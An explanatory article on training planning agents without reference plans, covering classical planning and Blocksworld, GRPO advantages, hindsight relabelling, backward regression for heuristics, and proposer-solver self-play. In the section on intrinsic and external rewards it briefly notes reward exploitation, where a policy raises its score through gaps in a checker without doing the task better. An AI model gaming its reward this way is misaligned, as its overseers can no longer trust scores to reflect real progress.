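# Training and testing planning agents without reference solutions

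## Planning, and what is missing without reference solutions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. Given a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, a planning agent must find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The goal might be to deliver parcels, rearrange blocks or book a trip. The field grew out of work in the 1960s on a wheeled robot called Shakey. For most of its history, planning meant search, in which a program called a solver (or planner) took in the rules and looked through action sequences until it found one that worked.

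Many newer planning agents instead learn a policy, which is a rule or model that picks the next action or writes out the whole plan. The policy is now often a large language model. It is usually trained on reference solutions, which are plans known to be good because an expert wrote them or a solver computed them. For many tasks nobody has such plans, so both training and testing need a substitute for them.

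### The planning problem

The standard definition descends from STRIPS, the planner that the Stanford Research Institute built for Shakey in 1971. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, write a classical planning problem as four sets, ⟨F, O, I, G⟩. F holds the atoms, basic facts that are either true or false, such as "block A is on the table". A state is the set of atoms true at one moment. I is the state at the start, G the atoms that must be true at the end, and O the actions. Each action o has preconditions pre(o), a list add(o) of atoms that it makes true, and a list del(o) of atoms that it makes false. The agent may take o in state s only if pre(o) ⊆ s, and the next state is then

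s′ = (s ∪ add(o)) \ del(o).

A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold when it is applied, and whose final state contains all of G. *GenePlan* (2026) measures plan quality with a common extension that gives each action a cost and defines a plan's cost as the sum over its actions. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost. If all actions cost the same, an optimal plan is a shortest valid plan.

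Classical planning assumes that the agent sees the entire state, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. A robot in a real kitchen can't rely on any of these assumptions, but the vocabulary of states, actions and goals still applies.

Since 1998 researchers have mostly written such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts: a domain file with the kinds of object, their possible relations and the actions, and a task file with the concrete objects, the start and the goal. The field's stock toy domain is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and one hand. Its PDDL rules, as *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives them, come to four actions:

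| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | hand holds x | x clear, x on table, hand empty |
| put down x | hand holds x | x clear, x on table, hand empty | hand holds x |
| stack x on y | hand holds x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | hand holds x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | hand holds x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

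("Clear" means that nothing is on top of the block and the hand isn't holding it.)

In one blocks problem, A, B, C and D are all on the table, the hand is empty, and the goal is "A on B and C on D". One valid plan is to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up C and stack it on D. The only other four-action plan moves C first, because the hand can hold only one block at a time. No valid plan is shorter, because A and C must each be picked up and stacked. There are infinitely many longer ones, since the agent can first pick up B and put it back down any number of times. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) makes the general point that there can be infinitely many plans if plans may revisit a state.

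A plan can fail here in two ways. It can contain an action that can't be executed, as in "Pick up A, pick up C", where the hand is already full at the second action. It can also run to the end without reaching the goal, as in "Pick up A, stack A on B", which achieves only half of it.

### What a reference plan does in training

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the usual procedure. A generator produced random PDDL problems in ten domains, a solver named Probe computed a plan for each, and VAL, the standard plan-checking program, confirmed that the plan was valid. The researchers collected 40,000 problems with their plans and trained a small language model to reproduce the plans token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The trained model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same ten domains.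 Agents that use tools or browse the web mostly learn in a similar way, but they imitate a stronger model instead of a solver. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) calls this the dominant pattern.

The reference plan has three uses in this arrangement. It is the text to copy. It also proves that the task has a solution, so no effort goes into impossible goals. Finally, it provides a measure of quality. For example, a valid plan of eight actions is wasteful if the reference plan has only four.

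Reference plans also have a less obvious use, which is to prepare a model for training on a validator's verdicts. Belcamino and colleagues trained a version of their model on VAL's verdicts instead of on plans to copy. When they started from the off-the-shelf model, rewards were extremely sparse because it hardly ever succeeded. They therefore trained it first on one pass of the reference plans, after which it sometimes succeeded and could learn from the verdicts.

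The measure of a plan's quality matters, even when its validity can be checked. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated planning tasks in plain language, each with a checklist of requirements instead of a reference plan. Training on an early batch of about 1,000 tasks brought no clear gain and made the model worse at following instructions in general. The researchers suspected that too many half-good plans were earning reward, and began to prefer tasks with a well-defined best solution. A later comparison, using data sets of similar size, supports their suspicion. Training on tasks with a well-defined best solution raised the average score on three instruction-following benchmarks by 7.06 points, compared with 0.75 points for tasks whose best solution was less definite.

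### Why there may be no reference plans

The most obvious reason reference solutions are missing is cost. Zhao and colleagues employed twenty professional annotators with planning experience to distil real scenarios into task types and later to audit the generated tasks, and 13.85% of the audited batch still needed a correction at the source. This work produced only tasks and checklists, and writing a good plan for each task would have been an additional expense. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that as models match or pass human experts in a specialty, reliable expert answers become hard to get at any price.

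Solvers cost less than experts, but they also can't supply a plan for every task. Corrêa and colleagues gave three leading solvers 360 new tasks in eight domains, with thirty minutes per task. The best solver completed 234. Choosing the best solver for each domain would raise the total to 253, leaving 107 tasks, presumably the harder ones, without a plan to copy. More computing time would reduce that number somewhat. Solver-made plans may also be a poor model to imitate in domains where language models plan better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model that newer ones have since replaced, solved 245 of the tasks. In the Childsnack domain it solved 44 of 45, while the best solver managed 31, so a model trained on that solver's plans would be imitating the weaker planner.

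Other tasks have too many good plans for a single reference to represent. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (Speck, Hecher and colleagues, 2025) counted plans for standard benchmark tasks. Among the tasks where counting succeeded, the median had more than 100 plans no longer than the best known plan, and the maximum was above 10¹⁵. When plans up to 50% longer were included, the median was more than a million. A single reference plan is therefore a nearly arbitrary choice. If the reference for the four blocks moves A first, a grader that compares texts will mark the equally short C-first plan wrong, and training by imitation will push the model away from it.

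### Checking a plan and finding one

Checking a plan often requires no reference solution. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) parses the actions, tests each action's preconditions against the current state, and tests the goal in the final state. A four-block plan requires four precondition tests and one goal test. The checker needs only the rules, and its work grows with the length of the plan.

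Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. Aiello and Georgievski explain that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. That describes the worst case, and a problem with four blocks is easy. But the gap between finding and checking also exists in practice, and outside planning. He et al. mention integrals, where testing a proposed answer at a few points is far easier than deriving it, and formal proofs, which can take people years to find but which a proof checker can confirm in seconds.

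The gap has limits, and some of them matter a good deal for training:

- Some plans are enormous. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs needs 1,048,575 moves, and the checker has to go through every one.
- Checking that a plan is *optimal* is not cheap in general. It means ruling out every cheaper plan, and deciding whether a plan of at most k actions exists is again PSPACE-complete. Impossibility is similar: a thousand failed attempts don't show that a goal is out of reach.
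- In hierarchical task network planning the agent has to break a large task into smaller ones by approved recipes. A checker that sees only the final list of steps must work out whether some combination of recipes could have produced it. That problem is NP-hard (no fast general method is known), according to *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024).
- If actions can turn out in several ways, one successful run proves little. The checker would have to cover everything that might happen.
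- Many goals have no formal rules behind them. No program can run "a relaxed weekend for a family with small children" to its final state.

### Learning from a score

Suppose, then, that something can score an attempt. Reinforcement learning turns scores into a better policy. The policy makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, the attempt receives a score r, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from the simplest version, REINFORCE, whose update for one rollout is proportional to

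(r − b) · ∇ log π(rollout).

Here π(rollout) is the probability that the policy gives to this rollout, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The baseline b is roughly the score to expect on this task. If the policy always scores 1, for example, b is about 1, and another score of 1 produces almost no update. Subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy.

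Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network, which is typically about as large as the policy itself, and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task G times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The weight on rollout i, its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

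that is, reward minus group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less. (The full method also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from the starting model.) No reference plan appears anywhere in the formula. In mathematics the reward usually comes from comparing the final answer with a stored correct one, but for the four blocks a program that knows the rules can supply it.

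With eight rollouts, and a reward of 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, the advantages come out like this:

| Valid plans out of 8 | Advantage of a valid plan | Advantage of an invalid plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most. All their rewards are the same, so each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard convention of setting the advantage to zero. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the numerator is also zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from eight failures or eight successes. This is why the sparse rewards that Belcamino and colleagues ran into are a problem. A policy that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will produce all-failure groups about 92% of the time.

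*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems whatever the cause. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provides more direct evidence. It discards uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. Adding this step to the rest of the recipe raised the score on a mathematics contest from 42 to 50. The step requires extra rollouts, and it can't help if the model can't solve any of the available tasks.

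The training signal is strong in the middle of the table. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the total signal is greatest when half the rollouts succeed: four successes have a combined advantage of 4, compared with 2.65 for a lone success. However, the lone success gets the largest weight of any single rollout, a side effect of the division that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) criticises. If the checker marked that rollout as a success by mistake, the error would get the same large weight.

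GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end, as Mishra and colleagues prove. If a plan picks up B and puts it down for no reason before building both towers correctly, training reinforces those two unnecessary moves along with the rest.

### Intrinsic and external rewards

GRPO accepts any numbers as rewards, so the result depends on where those numbers come from. He et al. divide rewards that need no human labels into two kinds. An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. It might be the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, which measures confidence, or a 1 for every rollout that agrees with the most common answer in the group. An external reward depends on something outside the model, such as a simulator, a program or a body of text.

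A majority vote and a check against the rules push the policy in opposite directions when the model usually makes the same mistake. Suppose five of eight rollouts for the four-block problem give the same invalid plan, beginning "pick up A, pick up C", and the other three are valid. The majority vote rewards the five invalid rollouts, while the rule check rewards the three valid ones.

Intrinsic rewards need no checker and apply to almost any task where answers can be compared. However, He and colleagues found that they tend to help at first and then do harm, because they amplify the model's existing tendencies. External rewards avoid this limit, but somebody has to build the checker or simulator, and any gap in it can lead to reward exploitation, where the policy raises its score without doing the task better. The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. He and colleagues count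 a model's verification of its own answers as an external reward, even when no outside program is involved, on the grounds that verifying is a separate and easier computation.

### Four questions, in order

Someone who sets out to train a planner without reference plans has to settle the following, roughly in this sequence.

1. Where do the goals come from? A state that the agent has already reached is certainly reachable, which makes it a safe goal, if perhaps a dull one. A second model can invent harder goals and aim for the half-solved range where GRPO learns most, but some of its inventions will be impossible or trivial.
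2. What scores an attempt? If the rules exist as a program, running it is hard to beat. If there are only written requirements, a grader has to apply them, and graders make mistakes. With neither, the model's own agreement or confidence is what remains.
3. Can the agent act in the real environment while it learns? Simulated blocks can fall a million times. For a robot arm or a live booking system, a learned model of the environment may have to stand in, and then its errors get into the score.
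4. What would reveal a fault? The training score is a poor witness, because training pushes it up whether or not the plans improve. It takes a separate test, preferably chosen before training starts: a kind of task the agent has never seen, a second checker, or just the same four blocks under different names.

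## Turning states already reached into goals

The easiest goals to produce are states that the agent has already reached. Every attempt ends in some state, and its actions correctly demonstrate how to get there, whatever the original goal was. In hindsight relabelling, the training program uses this demonstration by replacing the original goal with one that the agent did achieve.

In the four-block problem, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is "A on B and C on D". Suppose the agent picks up A, stacks it on D and stops. The attempt fails, and C can't go onto D until A moves again. But the same two actions are a shortest plan for the goal "A on D", so the program stores them as a demonstration for that goal. The new goal should be one that wasn't already true at the start. For example, "B on table" is true throughout, so a demonstration for it would only teach the agent to waste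 two actions.

### Hindsight experience replay

The idea dates from 1993. It became widely known when Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, combined it with neural networks. Their policy receives a goal as well as a state. Its reward is −1 after every step that leaves the goal unmet and 0 otherwise. The method also needs a function that names, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. For a robot that pushes a box, the function simply returns the box's position. Training then repeats four steps:

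1. Pick a start and a goal, let the policy act, and record every transition (state, action, next state).
2. Store each transition with the original goal and its reward.
3. Store it again with one or more goals that the agent reached in the same attempt, and recompute the reward for each.
4. Update the networks on random samples from the store.

Step 3 is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen for that goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues used algorithms related to Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state.

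Hindsight Experience Replay first tests relabelling reached states as goals on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent must match a target row. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows, so an untrained agent practically never succeeds. Q-learning alone solved the problem with up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved it with 50. On a simulated robot arm, the learner without relabelling failed at pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a box to a point in the air. With relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. To make the lifting task easier, half of its training attempts started with the box already in the gripper. This later proved unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table.

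States from later in the same attempt worked best as substitute goals, at four or eight per transition, and were the only choice that nearly solved the sliding task. States from anywhere in the training history worked worst. Using more than eight substitutes per transition hurt performance because too few examples with original goals remained in the store.

Relabelling can't help much with a goal the agent never gets near. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with distance. An agent may then become very good at reaching places close to where it started. The technique is still in use, and *GCHR* (2025) builds a newer method on the same relabelled transitions.

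### Imitating one's own attempts

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, removed the reward estimates and kept only imitation. In their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), the policy attempts a goal, the program relabels the attempt, and the policy learns to copy the relabelled actions as if an expert had chosen them. The improved policy then makes new attempts.

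The relabelling covers every pair of moments in an attempt. If the agent took action a in one state and was in another state h steps later, then a counts as a good action for getting from the first to the second in h steps. The attempt that put A on D passed through three states and gives three examples:

| State | Goal | Steps left | Action to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all blocks on table | hand holds A | 1 | pick up A |
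| all blocks on table | A on D | 2 | pick up A |
| hand holds A | A on D | 1 | stack A on D |

An attempt with 50 states gives 1,225.

It isn't obvious that copying one's own failures should lead anywhere good. Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound that partly explains it. Let J(π) be the probability that policy π is at the requested goal when the attempt ends, after T steps. Let J_GCSL(π) be the imitation score, which is the expected sum of the log-probabilities that π gives to the recorded actions, with each attempt's final state as the goal. Then

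J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T−1)α² + C,

where C doesn't depend on π, and α is the largest difference (in total variation distance) between π and the policy that collected the data. Better imitation therefore raises a floor under the success rate, provided that the policy changes only a little between rounds. "A little" is very little here. Their attempts last 50 steps, which makes the factor in front of α² equal to 9,800. A policy change of 0.01 already costs 0.98, and J can't exceed 1. The bound supports the direction of training more than it guarantees any particular result. A second theorem is more useful for classical planning: if actions have fixed outcomes and the collecting policy sometimes tries everything, the policy with the best possible imitation score also has the best possible success rate.

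An attempt succeeds if it ends at the goal, however long the route, so the training data can include detours. Suppose the agent picks up B, puts it back, picks up A and stacks it on D. All the blocks are on the table at the start and again after the second action. For the goal "A on D", this state therefore has two recorded actions, "pick up B" with four steps left and "pick up A" with two. A policy that is given the number of steps left can tell these cases apart, but one that isn't will learn to choose each action half the time. On average, it will pick up B and put it back once per plan, taking four actions in total, as many as the attempt it copied. Q-learning would do better with the same data. With a reward of −1 for each step that ends short of the goal, "pick up A" is worth −1 and "pick up B" is worth −3.

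Ghosh and colleagues mostly left the number of steps out of the policy's input, but the policy still took fairly direct routes in their simulated control tasks. They suspect that a network shared across all horizons tends towards direct behaviour. GCSL also matched or beat a learner with hindsight replay on most of those tasks. These results are encouraging for robot arms but weak evidence for symbolic planning, where two extra actions make a plan worse.

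Chance can also produce bad demonstrations. If the agent throws A across the table and it happens to land on D, relabelling records the throw as the way to put A on D. Zhang, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022) note in *C-Planning* that imitating relabelled actions is not guaranteed to find the best policy without extra assumptions, such as that actions have fixed outcomes.

### Working backwards from the goal

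The methods described so far are weakest when the goal is distant. Classical planning can get around this by working backwards from the goal. This usually produces a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. A search program uses the heuristic to decide which state to examine next, and greedy best-first search always picks the one with the lowest estimate. Since the search builds the plan from real actions, a bad heuristic wastes time but can't produce an invalid plan.

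*Learning Search-Space Specific Heuristics Using Neural Networks* (Yu, Kuroiwa and Fukunaga, 2020) gives two reasons why walking backwards from a goal is difficult. A goal is normally a condition that many states satisfy, so there is no single state to start from. Many actions also have no inverse among the available actions. One can guess a complete goal state and derive inverse actions from the rules, but the guess may be a state that no plan can reach.

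The alternative, regression, works on conditions instead of states. Take a condition x and an action a that makes part of x true and none of it false. Before the action, the state must have satisfied

x′ = (x \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

For the four blocks, one such walk looks like this:

| Steps from goal | Action undone | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A on B, C on D |
| 1 | stack C on D | A on B, hand holds C, D clear |
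| 2 | pick up C | A on B, C on table, C and D clear, hand empty |
| 3 | stack A on B | hand holds A, C on table, B, C and D clear |
| 4 | pick up A | A and C on table, all four blocks clear, hand empty |

The problem's starting state satisfies the last condition, so it gets the correct label, 4. A program can draw many complete states from each row by filling in the facts the row leaves open. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the state.

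Random walks can add unnecessary steps. If this walk continues by undoing "put down B" and then "pick up B", it reaches a condition labeled 6 that the same starting state also satisfies. A check for repeated conditions doesn't detect the extra steps, because the new condition also requires B to be on the table. Labels from regression can therefore be too high but never too low, since each is the length of a plan that works.

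*Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (Bettker, Minini and colleagues, 2022) measured the error in the labels on seven tasks small enough to compute every true distance. Random walks of up to 200 backward steps sampled states that were on average 8.8 steps from the goal, but whose labels averaged 43.3 (both geometric means over the tasks). In the sliding-tile puzzle, the average distance was 20 and the average label was 96. These walks used regression, so regression alone ensures only that the labels are upper bounds on the true distances.

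Taking minima brings them down. If several walks pass through the same state, that state can keep its lowest label. More powerfully, if one action leads from state s to a sampled state t, the label of s need not exceed the label of t plus the cost of that action, and a program can pass such corrections along until nothing changes. It also helps to stop the walks earlier. Bettker and colleagues set the limit for each task by dividing the number of possible facts by the average number of facts that an action changes. The next table gives the mean error of the labels in steps, for walks that start from the edge of a small exhaustive search around the goal:

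| Correction | Limit of 200 steps | Limit set per task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33.45 | 5.56 |
| minimum over duplicates | 31.28 | 4.92 |
| minimum over successors | 11.10 | 1.94 |
| both | 10.95 | 1.60 |

The choice of training states matters even when the labels are accurate. When every sample was labeled with its true distance, a heuristic trained on random-walk samples needed about 29 state expansions per search. One trained on an exhaustive search around the goal needed 133, because it had seen only states near the goal.

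O'Toole, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling from Pre-Images to Learn Heuristic Functions for Classical Planning*, tested a simple version on larger tasks. They ran five backward walks of 500 steps per task and drew training states from the conditions reached. Each state got the smallest label of any condition it satisfied. Half of the 100,000 training states were random, and these got the label 501 unless they satisfied a condition. In one variant, they favored undoing actions whose preconditions contained facts new to the walk. This variant solved 58.8% of the moderate test problems and 29.1% of the hard ones, compared with 57.0% and 24.4% for purely random walks. Training took under an hour per task, less than 1% of what earlier learned heuristics of this type needed. The best of those earlier heuristics solved 20.6% of the hard problems, even with ten hours per search instead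 of six minutes. But LAMA, a classical planner that needs no training, solved 93.0% of the moderate problems and 71.5% of the hard ones.

The random states mattered more than any other setting that O'Toole and colleagues varied. Bettker and colleagues confirmed the effect and found that it depends on giving these states high labels. With small labels, searches became far longer. They tentatively suggest that the high labels keep the search in regions where the network's estimates are good. Their full recipe solved 73% of a set of larger problems, up from 42% for plain random walks. FF, a hand-designed heuristic that ignores the facts an action makes false, solved 85%, but the comparison somewhat favours FF because the test problems were derived from tasks that FF could solve.

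In 2022, these heuristics took little compute to train but still lost to good classical planners. General language models have since become competitors too. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, one narrowly beat the best solver. The main reasons to use backward training now are that it takes little compute and that it suits searches that must evaluate very many states.

### Choosing which goals to practise

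A backward walk automatically produces goals at every distance, but a forward learner has to decide what to attempt next. It can learn much more from some reached states than from others.

One option is to prefer novel states, which pushes the agent to explore further. The closely related curiosity-driven exploration rewards states that a learned world model predicts badly. Novelty is easy to compute but doesn't measure usefulness, and an environment full of irrelevant objects has many novel arrangements. Another option is to practise goals of intermediate difficulty, which the policy reaches in some attempts and misses in others. This suits GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, but checking whether a goal qualifies takes several rollouts. A trained proposer can also aim for this range. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*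 (ICML 2026) combines automatic goal selection with a goal-reaching policy that trains without rewards or demonstrations. The agent first sees a demonstration at test time and infers from it which state to aim for.

If one particular distant goal matters, waypoints are a better fit. C-Planning picks an earlier state w from the agent's own history, sends the agent there first, and then on to the goal g. The ideal probability of choosing w is proportional to

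p(w reached from the start) × p(g reached from w),

with both factors measured for the current policy. Suppose that one candidate has the values 0.9 and 0.01, another 0.3 and 0.3, and a third 0.01 and 0.9. The products are 0.009, 0.09 and 0.009, so the middle candidate gets 83% of the choices. For the four blocks, "A on B" would be a natural waypoint. The method doesn't need to know these probabilities in advance, because a classifier trained on the agent's past attempts estimates them.

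Zhang and colleagues compared C-Planning with the same learner without waypoints. C-Planning was slightly slower on the easiest task, reaching for a point, and better on all the harder ones. In the largest maze it was the only method to make any progress. Adding a search over waypoints at test time didn't improve results further, so waypoints are apparently unnecessary once the policy is trained.

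### Reached states as tasks for language models

Relabelling doesn't fit directly into the usual training of language-model agents, because GRPO compares several rollouts of the same task and relabelling gives each rollout its own task. *State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by collecting reached states first and setting them as tasks afterwards.

A program takes random valid actions in a text simulation and saves what the simulation prints. It discards error messages, favours new texts, and replays each path three times to confirm that it gives the same text. The agent then starts from the same initial situation, with one of these texts as its target. It gets a reward of 1 if it makes the simulation print exactly that text and 0 otherwise. Training uses GRPO with eight rollouts per target and discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward, which keeps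 training focused on targets of intermediate difficulty.

The targets are observations, which may reveal only part of the state. Some list everything in a room, while others report only the latest action, such as heating a potato in the microwave, which makes the last step nearly obvious. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the median target came from step 116 of a random walk, but the agent has only 30 steps to reach it. Random walks overstate distances here too, so the gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. The sampling drops targets that are too far away, because every attempt to reach them fails.

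Lei and colleagues tested two small models from the Qwen3 family on ScienceWorld and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The figures are average success rates on the ordinary, human-written tasks, in per cent:

| Model and environment | Untrained | State2State only | Ordinary RL only | State2State, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| 4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
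| 8B, ALFWorld | 75.2 | 77.2 | 92.4 | 97.5 |
| 8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

On its own, State2State helped the small model a good deal in one environment but made it slightly worse in the other, possibly because exact matches were too rare. It helped the larger model only a little. Using it before ordinary reinforcement learning helped every time, but that second stage needs human-written tasks and a program that checks them.

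Preparing the model on reached states probably doesn't save compute. On ScienceWorld, the prepared 4B model needed about 50 steps of ordinary training to reach a score that otherwise took about 150, but the preparation itself took up to 80 steps, each using up to six batches of rollouts. The higher final scores are stronger evidence that preparation helps, because ordinary training ran until the unprepared model had levelled off. The best evidence comes from a transfer test in which the 4B model practised on ScienceWorld before training on ALFWorld. It then scored 89.4% if it had practised on reached states, 86.9% if it had practised on the human-written tasks for the same number of steps, and 86.1% with no practice.

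Random exploration also produced better targets than exploration by a stronger language model (55.5% against 52.6% after the full procedure on ScienceWorld). Lei and colleagues think the language model stayed too close to what people would ask for. In a trial on a simulated phone, the success rate rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, but that is only about four more successes in 117 test tasks.

### Forward or backward

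The first thing to check is whether the environment's rules are known. Regression needs the preconditions and effects of every action, or at least a function that returns a state's predecessors. Websites, robot arms and most simulators only run forwards, so their goals usually have to come from states reached that way.

A backward walk also needs a goal that can be written as a condition, such as "A on B and C on D". It can't start from "a tidy kitchen" until someone has decided which facts make a kitchen tidy. Forward practice can begin without that decision, but someone will have to make it before the agent can do the job.

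If every action can be undone, as in sliding-tile puzzles, one can work backwards from a known goal state using the ordinary actions, without writing out the rules. If some actions are irreversible, working backwards requires regression or derived inverses. Working forwards and treating the states reached as goals still produces correct demonstrations, but a careless move can make the rest of an attempt useless, so the agent needs an environment that can be reset.

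When both methods are possible, the number of goals is a reasonable basis for choosing between them. The heuristics of O'Toole and Bettker work from many starting states but only for one goal, so a new goal requires retraining. A goal-conditioned policy takes longer to become reliable at any one goal, but it can accept a different goal each time without retraining.

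## Letting one model set tasks for another

Goals generated by a random walk don't depend on what the agent can already do, so many are too easy or too hard. In proposer-solver self-play, a proposer model invents the tasks, a solver attempts them, and the solver's results determine the proposer's reward. The proposer no longer gets a reward for tasks the solver has mastered, which pushes it towards harder ones.

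A task invented by a model may be impossible, and it comes without a stored answer. Each version of the method therefore needs some evidence that the task can be solved and a way to check an attempt.

### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) developed the idea for agents in mazes, simulated physics and the game StarCraft. They named the proposer Alice and the solver Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops. The environment then resets, and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped. Alice's actions prove that this is possible. In a second version, Bob starts where Alice stopped and must restore the original state. This version only works if actions are reversible, because Alice reaching a state doesn't prove that Bob can get back from it.

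If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = γ · max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −γ · t_B,

where γ is a scaling factor. A failure by Bob counts as all the time that Alice left him, t_B = t_max − t_A. Suppose that γ is 1, the limit is 12 steps, and Bob can't yet stack blocks. If Alice puts A on B in two steps, Bob's failure counts as ten and she earns 8. If she builds both towers in four steps, it counts as eight and she earns 4. The easiest task that Bob can't do therefore pays best.

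Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if neither player can gain by changing alone, Bob must know the shortest route between any two states. If he were slow on some task, he could gain by speeding up when Alice set it, and if she didn't set it, she could gain by setting it and doing it quickly herself. The argument assumes a finite world with fixed outcomes, starting points that cover every state, and a policy that stores a separate choice for every pair of current state and goal. It doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium.

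In a hallway with 25 positions, Alice had to learn how to set useful tasks for Bob. When she moved randomly, she helped him at first but later held him back, because she rarely went far. The practice also had to resemble the real task. In one maze, the agent had to turn on a light before it could find the exit. When the light was usually on at the start of practice, Alice would turn it off. Undoing her changes taught Bob to turn the light on, which helped considerably, while repeating them taught him to turn it off, which helped little.

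In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) trained a model, Bob, to control a simulated robot arm using only goals set by another model, Alice. Alice rearranges objects on a table for a fixed number of steps, and receives a reward of 1 for any valid arrangement and 5 more if Bob fails to reproduce it. Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks in test tasks it had not been trained on. Training directly on those tasks made no progress, and even with several hand-made curricula the arm never learned to lift or stack.

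Whenever Bob failed to reach a goal, he also learned to imitate the actions Alice had used to reach it. This resembles hindsight relabelling, except that the attempt comes from another agent. Without this imitation, Bob solved none of the test tasks. He therefore did have reference solutions, which came from Alice rather than an expert. Such a reference proves that the goal is reachable and provides something to copy, but it may be clumsy or lucky. For this reason, Plappert and colleagues used Alice's actions only for goals that Bob had failed to reach.

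### Tasks in code and words

A language model can write a task down instead of acting it out. This allows many more kinds of task, but a written task doesn't automatically have a solution.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The solver sees part of this material and must supply the missing output, a suitable input, or the program itself. Each task must have an answer because the program ran, and Python also checks the solver's attempt. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained only on these tasks improved by an average of 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks. The same method would suit symbolic planning, where a proposer could write a start state and a sequence of actions, and applying the rules would give a final state from which to take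 the goal.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no such program. Its proposer and solver are two copies of one model, trained separately on mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Nothing guarantees that a question has an answer. Using another model, GPT-4o, to judge correctness, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the questions became harder. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter solver rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in those rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth.

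For agents that use tools, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, ask for more than a question. The proposer first tries out the tools, then writes a task in four parts. For the four blocks, they might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put A on B and C on D." |
| Checking function | code that returns true if the final state contains both facts |
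| Example solution | pick up A, stack A on B, pick up C, stack C on D |
| Three failure cases | do nothing; build only A on B; build only C on D |

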